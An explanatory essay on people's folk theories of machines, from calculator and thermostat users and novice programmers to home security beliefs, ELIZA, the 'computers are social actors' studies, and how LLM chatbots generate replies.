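# How people think computers and AI work: folk models of information processing and their effects

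## What is a mental model, and how do computers and chatbots process information?

People without technical training still form ideas about how the computers they use work. Some believe that the machine understands what they mean, or that a chatbot looks up its answers in a store of ready-made replies. Others are sure that a machine can do only what its makers wrote out in advance. Psychologists began studying these ideas in the early 1980s, when people who knew nothing about the design of calculators, word processors and personal computers started using them. Specialists in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, soon did the same, and since the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022 researchers have asked the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI). The ideas matter because people act on them, trusting answers they should check or never asking a machine for help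 it could give.

### Mental models, folk theories and conceptual models

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a thing operates, used to predict what it will do. In *Mental Models, Psychology of*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2002) gives the example that most people can say at once whether they would throw a potato or a potato chip further, even if they have never thrown either. By the definition in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a US National Academies report, a user has a mental model of a program if she can "run" it in her head, trying out an action and seeing what would follow. Plenty of users have no such model. On one university system, many people who wanted to print a file memorised two lines of near-nonsense commands. Such a user can print but has no way to work out what went wrong when nothing prints.

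The model a person uses affects which mistakes they make. In an experiment that Gentner describes, some people pictured electric current as water in a pipe and others as a crowd passing through gates. The water group made better predictions about combinations of batteries, while the crowd group did better on resistors, the components that limit a current. One person can also hold several models that contradict each other. Many novices, for example, explain a towel drying in the sun quite differently from a puddle evaporating, and never notice the mismatch.

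A folk theory is an informal explanation of how something works that a group shares and has learned from experience or conversation rather than formal study. The anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, wrote that it deserves the name "theory" because it applies to many similar situations, yields predictions and guides behaviour. Folk theories are usually broader than mental models, which tend to concern one device or situation. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation rather than a lack of education, and notes that researchers and policymakers can hold informal and technical accounts of the same system side by side.

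The distinction between a user's mental model of a system and a conceptual model, an accurate, simplified account made by designers, teachers or scientists, comes from Donald Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*. Much of the field's vocabulary still comes from this chapter. Norman calls the device the target system, *t*, the designer's or teacher's account of it C(*t*), and the user's mental model M(*t*). Researchers who study users can examine the device, and need a good C(*t*) before they start, but they cannot observe M(*t*) directly. They have to infer it from what users say and do, and the result is C(M(*t*)), the researcher's model of the user's model. If the inference is wrong, researchers may credit people with beliefs they do not hold.

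### What Norman saw people do with calculators

Norman drew six observations about mental models from watching people use calculators, text editors, digital watches, cameras and aircraft, some in long studies and others only informally. The models are incomplete, and people have a very limited ability to run them. They are unstable, because people forget the details of a system they have not used for a while. They lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. They are "unscientific", in that people keep superstitious habits they know are unnecessary because the habits take little effort and save thought. Finally, they are parsimonious, meaning that people will do extra physical work to avoid mental work.

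Norman's study of pocket calculators shows how these traits fit together. He gave people arithmetic problems on three kinds of calculator, asked them to think aloud, and questioned them afterwards. Only the simplest kind needed clearing before a new problem, and two presses of the button cleared it fully. Yet everyone cleared every calculator, pressing the button several times. Some said that a press might not register. Others said that the later presses cleared further registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, which was true of one machine but irrelevant on the others. In the middle of a problem, the same uncertainty had the opposite effect. One person needed to clear the display but hesitated for fear of wiping everything.

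The users all had experience with calculators. Norman did not think it was stupid of them to press CLEAR until they felt safe. This single rule works on any calculator, so they did not have to remember what each model needs.

### Two theories of the thermostat

Kempton's study of home heating looked beyond habits to full explanations. He chose the thermostat because nobody studies it at school, many people adjust it more than once a day, and its single dial makes their behaviour easy to record.

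He found two theories. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the setting. The furnace always runs at the same rate, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water, so a higher setting warms the house faster. Heating engineers accept the feedback theory as simplified but right. The valve theory was wrong for most American homes of the time.

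Kempton inferred the theories from interviews in Michigan. He first interviewed 30 households about energy in general, then held eight interviews with 12 people that focused on warmth and the thermostat. A farmer stated the feedback theory briefly, saying of the furnace that "she'll kick off automatically" once the house is warm. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, gave the fullest statement of the valve theory, comparing the thermostat lever to a car's gas pedal. In his account, the person at the dial, not the thermostat, held the temperature steady by matching the heat coming in to the heat leaking out. Bill called himself ignorant about these devices, yet he had a complete theory with operating rules. His theory was also hard to change. During the interview he worked out a partial feedback explanation for his parents' furnace, which he had heard going on and off at night. Seven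 months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old way.

To see whether people behave as their theories would suggest, Kempton used records from 26 identical townhouses in New Jersey, where Princeton researchers had logged the thermostat setting every hour for two years. In one of the two houses he described in detail, the setting changed when people got up, went out, came home or went to bed, and sometimes stayed the same for days. In the other, somebody moved the dial at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, over a range from 61 to 85°F (16 to 29°C). One would expect such constant adjustment from a person trying to balance a flow of heat by hand. But nobody had interviewed the New Jersey families, and Kempton conceded that a quarrel over the right temperature could produce the same pattern. People with an incorrect theory can also behave as if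 they held the correct one. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes avoided it because he considered it sinful waste, so on those days his settings looked like those of a man with the correct theory.

The study's best-known number is Kempton's estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. It rests on three small sources. Two of his 12 interviewees held the theory in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new rural houses, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house sooner. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, 24% to 46% would set the dial above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them just before. These sources show that the valve theory is common, but they are too small to support a national percentage. The variation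 among the students also suggests that many people have no settled theory until a question prompts one. Kempton suspected that most people combine the valve and feedback theories.

His more lasting contribution was to ask how well the wrong theory works. Someone who holds the valve theory turns the heat up when the weather turns cold. The feedback theory implies this is unnecessary, but in many houses it is the right thing to do, because draughts and uneven ducts leave some rooms cold. The same person sets the dial high when entering a cold house. The furnace runs no faster, but the person gets comfortable sooner, because clothes, walls and furniture warm up more slowly than the air, and warmer air compensates for this. The valve theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel. One woman's husband reasoned from the feedback theory that turning the heat down at night saves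 nothing, because the furnace must work to reheat the house. He was wrong, because a cooler house loses less heat all night, but he would have needed a theory of heat loss as well to see this.

The valve theory has drawbacks too. People who hold it adjust the thermostat needlessly, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn the dial back down. They also have to give up the theory before they can learn the engineer's account, whereas someone with the feedback theory only has to add detail. Kempton concluded that a theory that is good for designing a thermostat need not be the best one for using it. The same reasoning applies to software, where the practical test of a user's belief is which wrong decisions it leads to.

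### Later tests

Kempton (1986), in *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, combined interviews with thermostat records from seven Michigan houses that he and his colleagues fitted with instruments over two years. The feedback theory was the most common. One household, headed by a nutritionist, relied on the valve theory, and its thermostat setting varied between 50 and 86°F (10 and 30°C) with no daily pattern. In her first interview, the nutritionist described a regular schedule and a furnace that switched itself on and off, so Kempton at first thought the household used the feedback theory. After he reread the transcript and showed her graphs of her settings, she explained that she turned the dial up to get the house hot and then turned it back down, as one preheats an oven. Kempton wrote that two households whose behaviour fit their theories cannot prove that the theories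 caused the behaviour.

Later summaries have been less careful. Gentner says that constantly adjusting the thermostat is extremely wasteful of fuel. Kempton found no evidence of that in the Michigan house. The house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the thermostat at one slightly higher setting all day.

British researchers have had mixed success applying the two categories. In UK case studies, Revell and Stanton (2014), in *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, could match some people's accounts of the thermostat to the feedback theory, but found the other theories ambiguous when applied to it. Two further theories fitted other heating controls better. One is the timer theory, which the blog post *heating debate* (2009) describes as the belief that a control sets the share of time the heating is on. The other treats a control as a plain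 switch. In her doctoral thesis, Revell interviewed six householders and concluded that a single device was the wrong unit to study, because confusion about how the thermostat, the boiler and the other controls worked together explained the differences in their fuel use.

In *Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial* (2022), engineers at the University of Southampton analysed about a year of records from new electronic radiator valves in 47 flats. In 49% of the flats people behaved as the feedback theory would suggest, while 24.5% hardly touched the valves. The remaining 26.5% moved them almost daily between the extremes. This fits the valve theory, but the engineers thought these residents had probably kept a habit from the old manual valves, which people used either fully open or fully closed. They could not confirm this because they had no interviews about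 beliefs and little information about the residents' health. When researchers infer a person's theory from behaviour alone, habit from an earlier device remains a possible explanation.

### People misjudge how much they understand

Behaviour is an uncertain guide to what people believe, and their own estimates of how well they understand something are hardly more reliable. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism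 could get right, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their scores dropped. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, their knowledge of film plots, or their knowledge of procedures such as cooking pasta.

People often give lower ratings the second time whatever happens in between, so a drop between two ratings may not come from trying to explain something. To check for this, two of the three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) included a comparison group that explained nothing. Trying to explain still lowered the ratings. It also lowered them for things that people had not tried to explain. After struggling to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain one thing seems to lower people's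 confidence in their knowledge generally, as well as exposing a gap in what they know about that thing.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that the illusion arises because people focus on visible parts and neglect hidden ones, and because they mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. People should be prone to both errors with computers, since nearly all of a computer's workings are hidden. Bill erred in the other direction, calling himself ignorant although he had a full theory. So people's survey answers about whether they understand how AI works are weak evidence of what they know, and the better studies ask them to explain, draw or predict.

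### What an ordinary program does

To call a belief about computers mistaken, one needs an account of what the machine does. The control program in a digital thermostat is a convenient case, because it does by software what the feedback theory describes:

1. Read the room temperature from the sensor.
2. If it is more than half a degree below the setting, turn the furnace on.
3. If it is more than half a degree above the setting, turn the furnace off.
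4. Wait one minute, then go back to step 1.

A programmer writes steps like these in a programming language, and another program translates them into elementary instructions, which the computer stores in memory as numbers. The processor, the chip that runs the program, fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next, unless the instruction sends it to a different place in the sequence, as step 4 does here. Large programs have millions of instructions. Modern processors overlap and reorder some of the work, but the result is the same as if they had followed the written order.

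The thermostat's instructions determine what it does, even in cases nobody foresaw. Nothing in them represents comfort or the owner's wish to be warm by six o'clock. If the programmer types "above" instead of "below" in step 2, the furnace won't turn on when the house is cold. If the owner enters 200 instead of 20, the program compares the room's temperature with 200 unless the programmer added a check.

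### What happens to a question typed into a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Will my house warm up faster if I turn the thermostat all the way up?" The chatbot is an LLM-based system. At its centre is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to follow instructions. The company adds instructions, search, tools, stored memory and filters around the model. Ordinary programs run all of this as mechanically as a thermostat controls heating. Much of the work is multiplying and adding, and the numbers that decide the outcome, called weights, were set by training rather than written by a programmer.

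The first stage is pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the program shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and it repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Text about heating will include engineers' explanations and also the valve theory, stated with confidence by people like Bill. To predict such text well, a model has to capture both. The result is an approximation of how language tends to continue in a given context and, as Lin puts it, "not a table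 of canned completions."

A model straight from pretraining might continue the thermostat question with three more questions, as a web page would. Further training changes that. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use people's preferences between replies to compute a reward, then adjust the model so that its replies score higher. Companies now also reward correct results on tasks that a computer can check. Lin stresses that these methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the polite, helpful manner is part of the model itself. Filters are separate from this training. In the official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, software outside the model can interrupt or overwrite a reply on a politically sensitive topic.

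When the question arrives, the product combines it with the company's instructions and any earlier messages to form the model's input. The model returns probabilities for the first token of the reply. For example, "No" might get 0.6, "Not" might get 0.2, and hundreds of others might share the rest. A decoding rule then picks one token. It may always take the most likely, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a setting called temperature has made them more or less even. The chosen token is added to the input, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Many current systems generate a long stretch of working text this way before the answer the user sees. Because of the random draw, two people who ask the same question can get different wording and sometimes a different answer.

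The right answer depends on the equipment, because some heating systems do vary their output. If the user adds the make and number of her furnace, the model may generate a search request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. An ordinary program then runs the search and adds the relevant page of the manual to the model's input, and the model continues generating text. The model has not changed, but its next predictions now depend on the manual. In one test of factual questions that Lin cites, adding retrieved text improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 32.6% to 49.0%. Other tools work the same way, whether they run a calculation, edit a file or, in a connected home, change the thermostat setting.

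By the end of such an exchange, the information used for the reply is held in three places, which Lin calls parametric, contextual and external memory.

| Place | What it holds in this example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | General patterns about furnaces and about English, a compressed and lossy residue of the training text | Only when the company trains the model further |
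| The current conversation | The company's instructions, the question, the replies so far, the page from the manual | With every message; material drops out once the text exceeds the model's limit, the context window |
| Outside storage | A saved note about the user's furnace, logs of past chats, documents that the system can search | Whenever the product's software adds or deletes something |

Suppose the user opens a new chat a week later and asks whether she should still leave the dial alone at night. Her earlier question did not change the weights, and last week's conversation is not automatically included in the new input. If the reply mentions her furnace by name, the product's software has added a saved note or part of an old chat to the conversation before the model started its reply. Her words can affect the weights only if the company keeps the chat log and uses it to train a later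 version.

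## What do people get wrong about ordinary computers and programs?

Much of the early evidence about wrong ideas of computers comes from classrooms, because programming students' ideas can be tested quickly. A researcher can show students a few lines of code, ask what the computer will do, and then run the code to check their answers. Kempton had no such quick test for his thermostat owners.

### Three kinds of bug and a hidden mind

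According to psychologist Roy Pea's *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming* (1986), beginners from primary school to college make the same conceptual mistakes whichever programming language they learn. Pea sorted these "bugs" into three classes: parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism.

A parallelism bug is the assumption that several lines of a program can be active at the same time. Pea's example is a very short program, which in plain English reads:

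1. If SIZE equals 10, print HELLO.
2. Set SIZE to 1, then 2, and so on up to 10, printing SIZE each time.

SIZE is a variable, a named place in memory that holds a value. The program prints the numbers from 1 to 10 and never prints HELLO. But eight of 15 high school students in the second year of a programming course predicted that it would print HELLO after the 10.

| Moment | What the computer does | What the student expects |
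|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Compares SIZE with 10. Nothing has set SIZE yet, and in BASIC, a common teaching language of the time, an unset number counts as 0. The test fails and the computer moves on. | SIZE is not 10 yet, so the line waits. |
| Line 2, first pass | Sets SIZE to 1 and prints 1. | The same, with line 1 still watching SIZE. |
| Line 2, passes two to nine | Prints 2 to 9. | The same. |
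| Line 2, tenth pass | Sets SIZE to 10 and prints 10. Nothing sends the computer back to line 1. | Prints 10. The condition in line 1 is now true, so HELLO appears. |

To make HELLO appear, the programmer has to move the test inside the loop, the part of the program that repeats, so the computer runs it on every pass. Teachers still run into this mistake. Runestone Academy's *Teacher note*, written for an online programming course, warns that some students think an IF statement will "wait" for its condition to become true.

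An intentionality bug is the idea that a program has goals or foresees what will happen in its other lines. *Children's Mental Models of Recursive Logo Programs* (Kurland and Pea, 1983) records examples among children learning Logo, a language in which commands move a "turtle" that draws on the screen. One child read a line that only set when the program would stop and said, "this makes it draw a square," though the instruction to draw came further down. The child had worked out what the whole program was for and attributed that purpose to a single line.

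In an egocentrism bug, a student writing a program assumes that the code contains more of their meaning than they have put into it, so they leave out a step that any human reader would supply. A related mistake is to think that a variable's name tells the computer what the value means. Third Bit's *Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, a guide for programming teachers, points out that calling a variable "cost" does not guarantee that it holds a cost. An LLM-based coding assistant may use the name as a clue when it writes code, but the name has no effect on what the finished program does.

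Pea thought that all three classes of error came from a deeper one, the "superbug". Beginners act as if there were "a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language" that could interpret what they write. Such a mind would keep the whole program in view, know what the programmer wanted and fill in what was missing. Pea found this understandable, because until people meet a computer, they have given written instructions only to other people, who do all of these things.

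He called the hidden mind a default strategy and left open whether students follow it knowingly. Later teaching advice from Third Bit goes further, describing the superbug as the belief that computers understand what people mean as another human being would. A student could sincerely deny believing that and still expect HELLO to appear.

### A rival explanation

In 1985 the computer scientists Jeffrey Bonar and Elliot Soloway explained many of the same mistakes without assuming that students imagine a hidden mind in the computer. Before their first programming lesson, people already know how to write step-by-step instructions in ordinary language, such as recipes and directions. When students do not know what the programming language requires, they fall back on this knowledge. This is easy to do because programming languages borrow English words and give them narrower meanings.

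Beginners often expect a WHILE loop in Pascal, a teaching language of the 1980s, to stop as soon as its condition becomes false. The everyday word works that way, since someone who hears "while it is raining, stay under the tree" will leave when the rain stops. But the loop checks its condition only once per pass, before the pass begins, so if the condition becomes false halfway through, the computer still completes the pass. The everyday sense of "if" causes the same problem with Pea's program. "If the phone rings, wake me" means the listener should keep listening all night, and a student who reads IF that way will expect line 1 to keep checking its condition.

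Kurland and Pea also found that several children took Logo's commands STOP and END in their ordinary sense and concluded that a program would halt before it drew anything. These commands finish only the procedure (a named block of instructions) that is running, and the computer then returns to whatever procedure started it.

Soloway and his colleagues had also found that habits of planning matter. They asked students to write a program that reads numbers until it meets 99999 and then prints the average of the numbers before it. Most people would read a number, deal with it, and go back for the next. Pascal's WHILE loop suits a less natural order, with the first number read before the loop and each later one at the end of a pass. Students finishing a semester of Pascal did surprisingly badly, but they did better with a version of the language that let them leave a loop in the middle. A belief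 that the computer has a hidden mind would not explain that improvement.

Parallelism bugs are weak evidence that students imagine a hidden mind in the computer, because an IF statement could wait for its condition without intelligence, as a smoke alarm does. A student who thinks line 1 keeps monitoring SIZE in this way will make the wrong prediction even if they see the computer as entirely mechanical.

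Some of the children's other remarks are harder to explain by the everyday meanings of English words. One girl did not understand an IF statement, so she assumed the computer would ignore it. No everyday meaning of "if" leads to that conclusion, which treats the computer's understanding as dependent on her own. This evidence comes from only one child in a group of seven.

Two experiments could help separate the explanations. In one, a teacher would replace IF with an invented symbol, define it, and see whether students still expected it to wait. The mistake should become rarer if it comes from the English word, but not if it comes from a belief in a hidden mind in the computer. The other would change the waiting line's instruction, for example to "If SIZE equals 10, erase everything." Students who rely on the everyday meaning of "if" should expect the screen to go blank. Students who imagine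 an interpreter that wants to help should be less likely to expect this, since erasing the numbers would defeat the purpose of printing them. Neither team ran these experiments. On the evidence they collected, the everyday meanings of the words explain the errors about IF, WHILE and STOP well enough, and Pea's account is most useful where students leave things out or expect the machine to share their purpose.

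Many mistakes probably have neither cause. *A Curated Inventory of Programming Language Misconceptions* (Chiodini, Moreno Santos and colleagues, 2021) lists 198 misconceptions, so teaching people that computers have no hidden mind is unlikely to correct them all.

### Children who read recursion as looping

Kurland and Pea mainly studied how children respond when a program doesn't do what they predicted. The seven children, aged 11 and 12, were in their second year of Logo and had spent an average of more than 50 hours programming in class. Each child explained a short program aloud, then acted it out line by line, drawing with a pen on paper in place of the turtle. The researchers then ran the program. If its drawing differed from the child's, they asked the child why and gave them another program of the same kind.

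All seven predicted the simple programs correctly, including those that repeated a command a fixed number of times. The hardest programs used recursion, in which a procedure contains an instruction to run itself. One of them amounts to this, starting with a side of 80:

1. If the side is 10, stop.
2. Run this whole procedure with the side halved.
3. Draw a square with this side.
4. Move along by the length of this side.

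When the computer reaches line 2, it pauses the procedure and starts a copy with a side of 40. That copy pauses at its own line 2 and starts one with a side of 20, which starts one with a side of 10. The last copy stops at line 1. This ends only that copy, so the computer goes back to the one with a side of 20 and continues from line 3, drawing a square and moving along. Then it finishes the copy with a side of 40, and then the original. This leaves three squares in a row, each with sides twice as long as the one before.

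None of the children predicted this drawing or the one made by the second program of the same type. They all tended to read recursion as a loop. One boy explained that line 2 sends the computer back to the beginning with a smaller side, so it never reaches the drawing, and that the program ends when the side reaches 10. He therefore drew a dot. The three squares bewildered him, and he could not explain them.

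When he reached the same kind of line in the next program, he guessed from what had just happened that the computer was "not going to listen to that command" and would skip it. He was wrong again. He then asked, "Is this the same language we used last year?" and said that, in his experience, naming a program in the middle of a program made the computer go to that program. He could state this roughly correct rule, but when he traced a program he went back to the loop.

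Thinking of recursion as a loop had worked for the boy before. When a procedure's last instruction is to run itself again, which is called tail recursion, the paused copies have nothing left to do when the computer returns to them. The drawing is then the same as a loop would produce, and he predicted it correctly. Like the valve theory of the thermostat, his model gave right answers in the cases he usually met, so he had no reason to look for another, and seeing results that contradicted it did not lead him to one. Kurland and Pea concluded that children need instruction to get past such models, whereas Seymour Papert, one of Logo's creators, had hoped they would discover powerful ideas by exploring.

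More teaching did not solve the problem quickly. *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (Kurland, Pea and colleagues, 1986) followed a class of 15 high school students through a second year of programming. The students had a lesson every school day with an experienced teacher whom the researchers rated as excellent, and the Logo course concentrated on the order in which a computer carries out instructions. At the end, only five students could trace that order through a short Logo program. Four understood tail recursion well, but none could follow the harder kind of recursion that the younger children had also failed to understand.

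The course covered six languages in one year, which may have left too little time for any of them. Still, the results fit the findings reviewed in *Learning and Teaching Programming* (Robins, Rountree and Rountree, 2003), which covers research on novices. Beginners tend to work through a program line by line instead of seeing its larger units, and novices take roughly ten years to become experts.

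### Calculators and the notional machine

Teachers who want to replace a wrong model don't have to teach a description of the hardware in its place. In a 1983 chapter on pocket calculators, published in the same book as Norman's, the psychologist Richard Young distinguished two kinds of model. A surrogate is an imagined mechanism that gives the same results as the device, so a person can use it to work out what any sequence of keys will do. A mapping is a rule for turning a task into key presses, and it need not include a mechanism.

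For the cheapest calculators, the mapping is "type the sum as you would write it." It is easy to learn and works for nearly everything people want to do, but it fails on a sum such as 2 + 3 × 4. The correct answer is 14, because multiplication comes first. A simple four-function calculator shows 20. It stores the 2 and the plus sign, completes the waiting addition when the user presses the multiplication key, and then multiplies the resulting 5 by 4. Someone whose surrogate includes a stored number and a waiting operation could predict this, but that is a lot to keep in mind for a problem that seldom comes up.

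Other calculators use reverse Polish notation, in which the user enters both numbers before the operation (2, ENTER, 3, plus). The keys no longer follow the written sum, so the paper-and-pencil mapping is little help, but the surrogate is simple. Numbers go onto a pile, and each operation takes the top two and puts back the result. Young's argument concerns which models suit which designs and does not establish what users believe. It does suggest that a person who gets 20 may have followed a rule that had always worked, without assuming anything about the calculator's intelligence.

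Programming languages have no rule as simple as "type it as you would write it", so beginners need something closer to a surrogate, a model that stands in for the machine. In 1981 Benedict du Boulay, Tim O'Shea and John Monk called this the notional machine, an idealised computer whose properties depend on the programming language and not on the hardware. A student of BASIC learns to control a BASIC machine, and a student of LISP, a language built around lists, learns to control a different one, even if both use the same computer. They wanted teachers to keep the notional machine simple and let students see it working.

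For Pea's program, a notional machine needs only a box labelled SIZE and a finger that points at one line at a time. The finger starts at line 1, when the box holds 0, and moves down. It never goes back to line 1, so HELLO cannot appear. For the Logo program, the machine also needs a pile of paused copies of the program, each with its own box for the side and a mark at the line where it stopped. The boy who drew a dot had no such pile in his mental picture, so he had no place for the computer to return to.

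Runestone Academy recommends a routine much like Kurland and Pea's. Students predict the output of a program with a waiting IF, compare it with what happens, and try to explain any difference. But they also step through the program in a tool that shows which line the computer is on. Kurland and Pea's children saw only the finished drawing, so they could see that they were wrong but not where. That may be part of why they kept thinking of the program as a loop.

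Later writers have used the term "notional machine" more loosely. *Notional Machines in Computing Education* defines it as a teaching device that helps students understand some aspect of programs or programming, and argues that its main use is to teach them what to attend to and what to ignore. On this view, a finger and a box work if they shift students' attention from what a line seems to be for to when the computer reaches it.

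### Viruses and hackers

Most people never write a program, but anyone with a computer has to decide what to do about security. For a study published in 2010, Rick Wash interviewed 33 people about the threats to their home computers and what they did about them. He found eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers. He was looking for the range of ideas, so he did not estimate how common each one is.

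Some people knew only that viruses were bad, so they had no firm reason to follow any particular advice. Others thought a virus was badly written software that makes a computer crash. In this view, people catch a virus only by downloading and running it, so careful users don't need antivirus software. People who thought viruses were mischief expected them to delete files or display annoying messages. Those who believed criminals use viruses to collect personal and financial information took antivirus software seriously, but they had little reason to make backups, because a thief can copy data without destroying it.

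Ideas about hackers had similar effects. Some interviewees pictured young show-offs who break into computers and do damage as a kind of digital graffiti, a view that makes backups sensible. Others pictured burglars who search any computer they can enter for bank details. Others pictured criminals who go after "big fish", meaning rich or important people and organisations, or skilled contractors who steal large databases for criminals. People who held either of these last two views could see little reason to protect a home computer, since they thought hackers wouldn't bother with it.

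Wash's interviewees, like Norman's calculator users, had reasons for what they did. They followed the advice that made sense against the threat they had in mind and ignored the rest. Their mistake differs from that of Pea's students, who expected the machine to interpret too much. Many of the home users imagined a person at the other end and judged their risk by what that person would want from them.

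This reasoning fails against botnets, networks of home computers that attackers have taken over and use to send spam or attack other people's systems. The attackers want many connected machines and may not care what is stored on them. An infected computer often seems to work normally, so its owner sees no crashes, mischief or missing files. Much of the breaking in is automated, and a program that tries one internet address after another will reach a student's old laptop as easily as a bank.

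## Why do people treat a machine like a person when they know it is a machine?

Pea left open whether students who expect a program to fill in what they left out think that it contains a mind. The same question applies to people who thank a chatbot or swear at a printer. Anthropomorphism means describing or treating a non-human thing as if it had human traits, while mind attribution means believing or saying that it has mental states such as intentions or feelings. Some users credit chatbots with minds, but a person may be polite to a machine and still say, if asked, that it feels nothing. Researchers and philosophers have offered four main explanations. The debate goes back to a 1960s program simple enough that a reader could work out its replies by hand.

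### How ELIZA produced its replies

In *ELIZA* (1966), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a program that carried on typed conversations in English. The program only matched and rearranged words, following a script of keywords and rules. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by turning their own statements back to them.

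In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "My mother takes care of me." The program handles the sentence like this:

1. It looks up each word in its list of keywords and finds "my", the only word here with reply rules of its own. It also swaps first and second person, so the text becomes YOUR MOTHER TAKES CARE OF YOU.
2. It tries the first template listed under "my". This fits any text in which "your" comes somewhere before a word that the script labels as family. "Mother" has that label, so the template fits and cuts the text into pieces. The last piece is TAKES CARE OF YOU.
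3. The template has four reply patterns, which the program uses in turn. It used the first, TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, when the user mentioned her mother a moment earlier. The second consists of the words WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY followed by the last piece.
4. It types WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU.

The user answers "My father", and the third pattern puts "your" before the family word, producing "YOUR FATHER". The script contains no description of what mothers do or what care is. If she had typed the nonsense phrase "My mother seven of green", the program would have replied "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY SEVEN OF GREEN".

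When a sentence contains no keyword, the program replies with a stock remark such as PLEASE GO ON, or with a sentence it stored earlier in the conversation. Near the end, the user types only "Bullies," and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come. It had stored a reworded copy of her earlier remark about him, but the reply reads as if a therapist had connected bullying with the boyfriend. These rules account for the conversation. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that when a team recovered the original code and ran it with the published script, the program followed the printed dialogue except in two places.

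### What Weizenbaum saw his users do

Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has because its output reads like conversation. The original evidence for it is thin. Weizenbaum wrote that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, what he had told them beforehand, or how he tried to convince them. He sketched experiments in which people would be told they were typing to a human in another room, or to a machine, while he made the script gradually worse, but he reported no results. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he had not meant the program to be a chatbot.

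The best-known story comes from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was a program, but after typing a few lines to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum also recalled that people accused him of spying when he suggested examining the conversations they had held with ELIZA overnight. Some retellings merge the two stories, so that the secretary is outraged to learn that he can read her sessions.

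The secretary's request to be left alone with ELIZA shows that someone can confide in a program she knows to be a program, but it reveals little about why. It does not show that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people also want privacy when they write a diary, and the person she sent away was her boss.

Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users supply the understanding the program lacks. He had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says that she went for a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats," she assumes that he has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users make the same assumption. If a reply makes no sense, a user may at first invent a cleverer reason for it. The impression of understanding collapses only when the excuses become too strained.

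### Social rules applied without thinking

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University set out to show that people respond socially to computers even when the machine isn't designed to seem human. They called the idea "computers are social actors", or CASA. They began from a rule of ordinary manners. You will probably be kinder about a book if its author asks how you liked it than if somebody else does (Reeves and Nass, 1996).

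One experiment tested whether people are polite to a computer that asks for feedback on its own work, as they might be to an author. Each student sat at a machine that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then gave a 12-question test, told every student that they had got the same eight right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, including "friendly", "competent" and "fair". Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. The tutoring computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no voice or picture. Yet students who answered on it gave an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who had moved to the other machine. Their ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

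In 2000 Nass and Moon proposed that people treat computers like people out of mindlessness, the habit of acting on a familiar cue without thinking about the situation. Cues such as words on a screen and a teacher's role have always come from people, so they set off habits learned with people, and the user never stops to ask whether a computer has feelings to hurt. On this account anthropomorphism is not the cause, because the students did not believe the machine was like a person. The account also covers the effects of a computer's voice. When a computer taught facts in a male voice, people afterwards rated it as knowing more about technology than about romance, and a female voice had the opposite effect.

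Reeves and Nass predicted that everyone, whatever their age or knowledge, would treat machines like people, and that experience would not remove this response, because human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially.

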